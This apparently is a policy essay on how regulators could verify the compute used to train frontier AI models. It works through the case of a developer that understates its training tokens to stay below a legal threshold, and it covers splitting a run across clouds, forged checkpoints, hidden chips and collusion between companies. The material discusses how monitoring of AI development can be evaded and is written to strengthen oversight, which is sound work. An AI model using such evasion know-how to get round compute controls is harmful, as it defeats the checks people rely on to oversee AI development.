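People disagree about how much comparing different parties' records could achieve. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud operators who combined their records could probably recognise a large training run even if the developer had split it among them. Barnett (2026) worries in *The Closing Window* about chips that are missing from everyone's records, such as smuggled ones, and about governments that won't trust the monitoring. The companies are also often each other's customers and investors, so they may not want to contradict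 one another.

### One training run in four sets of records

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s from one cloud operator for ninety days. It trains a model with 850 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes:

6 × (850 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations

This total is just above the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The developer tells regulators that it used only 10 trillion tokens, which halves the reported total to 5.1 × 10^25 and puts the model outside that law. It still has to notify the European Commission, whose threshold is lower. It then sells access to the model through its own API.

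| Party | Relevant records | What they imply about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Delivery of at least 40,000 H100s to the operator or its supplier | At most 3.1 × 10^26 operations on 40,000 chips in ninety days |
| Cloud operator | A bill for 86.4 million chip-hours, and perhaps power and traffic readings | About 1.05 × 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation |
| Developer | Training logs, checkpoints, and the number of weights and tokens | 1.02 × 10^26 operations |
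| API provider | Accounts, queries, answers and a copy of the weights | The number of weights, but not of tokens |

The chip seller can't expose this lie because the maximum it can calculate, which assumes that every chip ran at peak speed throughout, is three times the true total and six times the reported one.

The API provider can work out the number of weights from the file's size, about 1.7 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If the developer had understated that number and another company hosted the model, the host could have contradicted the developer. But the host can't tell from the file how many tokens went into training.

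The cloud operator's bill doesn't fit the developer's report. If the developer used the chips only for the reported run, the run achieved just 17% of their peak speed, half the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $173 million, and few companies would waste half of that.

### Innocent explanations

A regulator who noticed the mismatch couldn't yet accuse anyone of lying, because the developer may have used half of the chip time for something else.

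It might say that those chips were answering queries to its previous model. The API provider's records can help check this, even though they contain nothing about training. If the previous model had 500 billion weights, each token took about 10^12 operations, so the missing 5.1 × 10^25 operations would have processed 51 trillion tokens. If the logs record only 3 trillion, they explain about 6% of the gap. Chips often do inference less efficiently than training, but even a fourfold allowance for this would leave about three quarters of the gap unexplained.

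In this case the logs belong to the developer, which could invent some queries but would have more trouble inventing the matching revenue. At $5 per million tokens, 51 trillion tokens would bring in $255 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), suggests financial audits for this sort of check. It notes that a company could forge the documents, though this is harder if its staff can report the forgery. An audit would also reveal little about free users or the developer's own use of its models.

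Experiments are a more plausible excuse. OpenAI spent much of its compute on them in 2024, so a developer that spent half its chip time that way would not be unusual. The operator's network readings could help check this claim, because experiments usually run on separate groups of chips. If all 40,000 chips exchanged data with one another for the whole ninety days, they were probably working on one job.

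A failed run is the hardest excuse to rule out. The developer could say that it trained for 45 days, found a serious mistake and started again from scratch. The operator might see all the chips stop and restart on day 45, but it would see the same if the run had paused for repairs and resumed from a checkpoint. The regulator would have to ask the developer for the logs and checkpoints of the abandoned run. An honest developer could probably produce them, unless it had deleted them to save space.

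The comparison therefore gives a regulator a good reason to ask for the developer's internal records, and an idea of what to look for in them. However, it can reveal only large lies. If the developer had reported 9.9 × 10^25 operations, it would also have avoided California's threshold, and no cloud operator could detect a 3% error from a bill. European guidelines allow a 30% error in any case. A regulator should probably request logs from every developer whose bill suggests a total near the threshold, whatever total the developer reports.

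The chip seller's records become important if the cloud operator lies too. Suppose the operator tells the regulator that it rented the developer only 20,000 chips. If the seller's records show that the operator received 40,000, the operator has to say who used the other 20,000. It could name another customer, but then the regulator can ask that customer.

### Dividing the run between two clouds

Now suppose the developer rents 20,000 H100s from each of two operators. Each operator estimates that the developer used about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, which almost exactly matches the false report. A regulator who asked only one of the operators would believe the developer.

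Adding the two estimates restores the total of about 1.05 × 10^26. The sum doesn't prove there was one run, because the developer could have trained two separate models of 5.1 × 10^25 operations each. But the developer reported only one model, so it would have to explain the other half of the operations.

Seferis and Fist propose a way to do this addition routinely:

1. Each cloud operator identifies its customers and records the compute, duration and data traffic of their large jobs.
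2. It shares these records with the other operators or with a central body, using an identifier in place of the customer's name.
3. The operators or the central body add up one customer's jobs where their timing or the traffic between them suggests that they belong together.
4. If the total passes the legal threshold, someone investigates.

The authors accept that this will produce false alarms, which they prefer to missing a dangerous run. They don't claim it would stop a determined developer altogether. They assume developers want to finish within about 18 months, and they count the method as a success if avoiding it would take three years or more, since the model would be out of date by then.

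They admit that the method could fail if training techniques change enough, in which case operators might need signed evidence from the hardware itself. They recommend that governments follow the research closely.

The arithmetic behind the proposal is sound, and operators already collect much of the information. But Seferis and Fist rely on assumptions about clouds and customers and did not test the method on real records. They note that the public data sets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

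Some of the assumptions look doubtful. One is that a false alarm does little harm, because only a few companies can afford frontier training, which they put at around $100 million. But the method has to record jobs well below the legal threshold to add them up. For a threshold of 10^26, they suggest starting at 10^24. At 34% utilisation, a customer would reach that in ninety days with about 380 H100s, which would cost less than $2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many companies can afford that, so adding up jobs would conflict with the aim of leaving smaller customers alone.

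The method also depends on both operators giving the customer the same identifier. If a customer signs the two contracts through subsidiaries with different names, someone has to establish that the subsidiaries have the same owner, so pooling would work much better after thorough ownership checks.

Seferis and Fist hope that operators might exchange records voluntarily. The contracts described earlier make this unlikely, since CoreWeave may need Meta's written approval to share almost anything it learns about Meta. CNAS (2026) pointed out in June that US cloud operators have no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The November 2026 export rule doesn't fill this gap, because it creates no common record of training jobs and doesn't cover data centers in the United States. Two US operators could therefore each hold half of the evidence without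 having to report it.

### When the companies aren't independent

In the example, the cloud operator had no stake in the developer's lie. Real companies have closer business ties, and some fill several roles. Cen and colleagues began their map of the industry with 36 major model providers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first three are also cloud operators. Meta keeps its computing power mainly for its own use, according to Heim and colleagues, though it rents additional capacity from CoreWeave. OpenAI and Anthropic own little hardware and rent most of what they use. The list of model providers also includes NVIDIA, the largest chip seller.

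If the developer in the example had owned its 40,000 chips, there would be no cloud bill, and the power and network readings would come from the developer itself. The chip seller could still confirm how many chips it delivered, but the developer might have had them for two years and used them for dozens of projects. The regulator would no longer know that the developer had paid for these chips for these ninety days, which is what made the report look wrong.

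Google's chip count is even harder to check because Google designs many of its own chips. The regulator would have to get the count of those chips from whoever manufactured them.

Heim and colleagues say that such a company shouldn't be able to escape their rules by classing its chip use as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer. That rule is necessary, but it only obliges the company to keep records, which somebody else still has to check.

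A cloud operator that has invested in its customer is a less serious problem. The two companies keep separate books and employ different people, so a false report would require both to cooperate and more people to keep quiet. Collusion may be harder for a developer that uses two clouds, as Anthropic did with Amazon and Google in 2024, because both operators would have to join in. However, neither operator's records would cover all of the developer's cloud use.

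Financial ties can also be circular. Cen and colleagues describe arrangements in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. They mainly worry that such deals can inflate market values, but the deals would also discourage honest reporting, because a company that exposed its customer could lower the value of its own shares. A regulator comparing two companies' records should therefore first ask both what stake each holds in the other.

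Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to decide whom to blame. A cloud operator can usually notice a violation on its machines sooner than an outside inspector. A prompt report suggests that the customer acted alone, but without one, the operator may have been complicit. This would give an operator that has invested in a developer a strong reason to report violations, but only if the law clearly defines what the operator should have noticed. A mismatch with several innocent explanations would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of complicity.

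### What outsiders can estimate

Some evidence comes from outside the developer, its cloud operator and the chip seller. Satellite images can show where a large data center is, and infrared images may help to find a hidden one. Suppliers of other specialised equipment have their own sales records. A rough check of whether a claim is plausible can also help. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

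Electricity is probably the best evidence of size. By the figures of Sastry and colleagues, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling. Suppose an analyst learns from the electricity company that the developer's building draws 65 megawatts, and thinks that cooling and other equipment add between 10% and 40% to the power used by the servers. The number of chips is then between:

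65,000 ÷ (1.25 × 1.4) ≈ 37,000 and 65,000 ÷ (1.25 × 1.1) ≈ 47,000

This power figure gives a decent estimate of the number of chips, assuming that they are H100s and that the figure is the actual draw rather than the maximum in a permit. The estimate would be most useful when the developer owns the building, because the analyst could use it to check a number that would otherwise come mainly from the developer and its suppliers. But it wouldn't show how many models the chips had trained.

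Estimates become much less precise when analysts try to work out who used the chips. The top of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom, so a developer could report half its actual total and still fall within a range that wide.

Outsiders also can't easily show that they have found all the AI computing power. Barnett says that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's supply, but warns that the remainder could be large enough to matter. If inspectors could account for 99% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted in January 2026, the missing 1% would be 150,000, nearly four times the cluster in the example. Many of these would probably be in small groups that are hard to use together, although Barnett expects progress in distributed training to make this easier. Others might be in military data centers, which governments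 may refuse to open to inspectors from a rival state.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues plan for a more difficult opponent than a dishonest company. They assume that a government may be helping its chip designers, cloud operators and developers to deceive another government. To be confident of compliance, the other government would need to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
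- That work followed the rules.
- Known data centers did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

A cheat will fake whichever of these is easiest, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle establish all four points by itself, with the others as backup.

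| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of the work they did | Skilled attackers can probably defeat current chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides trust log samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
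| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about agreed subjects | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensor layer resembles the comparison in the worked example. One sign of cheating is that the declared work seems to have taken too long for the number of chips, as in the false report, where utilisation is 17%. Inspectors would then choose random segments of the declared training and repeat them from saved checkpoints on chips they trusted, and the results should approximately match. To pass, the developer in the example would have to forge a set of checkpoints that led to the finished model in half the real number of steps. Baker and colleagues say that a developer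 might fool such a test, and they list better defences as an open problem.

Inspectors could check inference in a similar way, but somebody would have to keep users' prompts so that inspectors could re-run them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. The main obstacle is privacy, particularly for customers who have negotiated zero data retention. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts for only a few days, or storing a small random sample.

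The six-layer proposal treats financial audits, suppliers' documents, satellite images and workload classification only as supplements. Seferis and Fist's paper considers a different adversary, so the two approaches don't necessarily conflict. Ordinary business records are useful when at least one of the companies is honest, as a cloud operator with no stake in the developer probably is. They are much less useful when a government can order every company involved to give the same false account. Combined records therefore look promising for enforcing a domestic law on developers that rent their chips, weak as the basis of a treaty between the United States and China, and somewhere in between for developers with their own data centers.

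### What is ready to use

Another report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), makes pessimistic assumptions but still concludes that countries could verify compliance with treaty rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, that effort would include building and installing special-purpose verification hardware. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they studied still need years of research, but that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

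One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas would reduce the need for records. Inspectors could let small groups of chips, perhaps 128 each, communicate quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. If the chips in the two-cloud example had been limited like this, inspectors would have had much less reason to ask whether the chips were working together.

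Ansari complains that existing policies on AI hardware assume they are technically feasible without showing it. Practical trials so far support this complaint. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations on protected hardware. The pilot provided useful experience in testing a model without exposing its secrets, but it did not check how much compute anyone had used. Baker and colleagues also mention $4.1 million in grants for one family of hardware mechanisms in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Together, these sums are less than a tenth of the rent in the worked example.

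Whistleblower programs need much less research. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 named 529 and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. Quite a few of them would know how many tokens went into training, as would some of the cloud operator's engineers, but they may never see the number their employer gave the regulator. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially view the claims that concern their own work and regularly meet the inspectors in person. In the example, an engineer who had prepared 20 trillion tokens of data could see that the company had declared 10 trillion and would know that the report was false. This will work less well as developers hand more of their engineering to AI agents, because fewer people will know the true figure.
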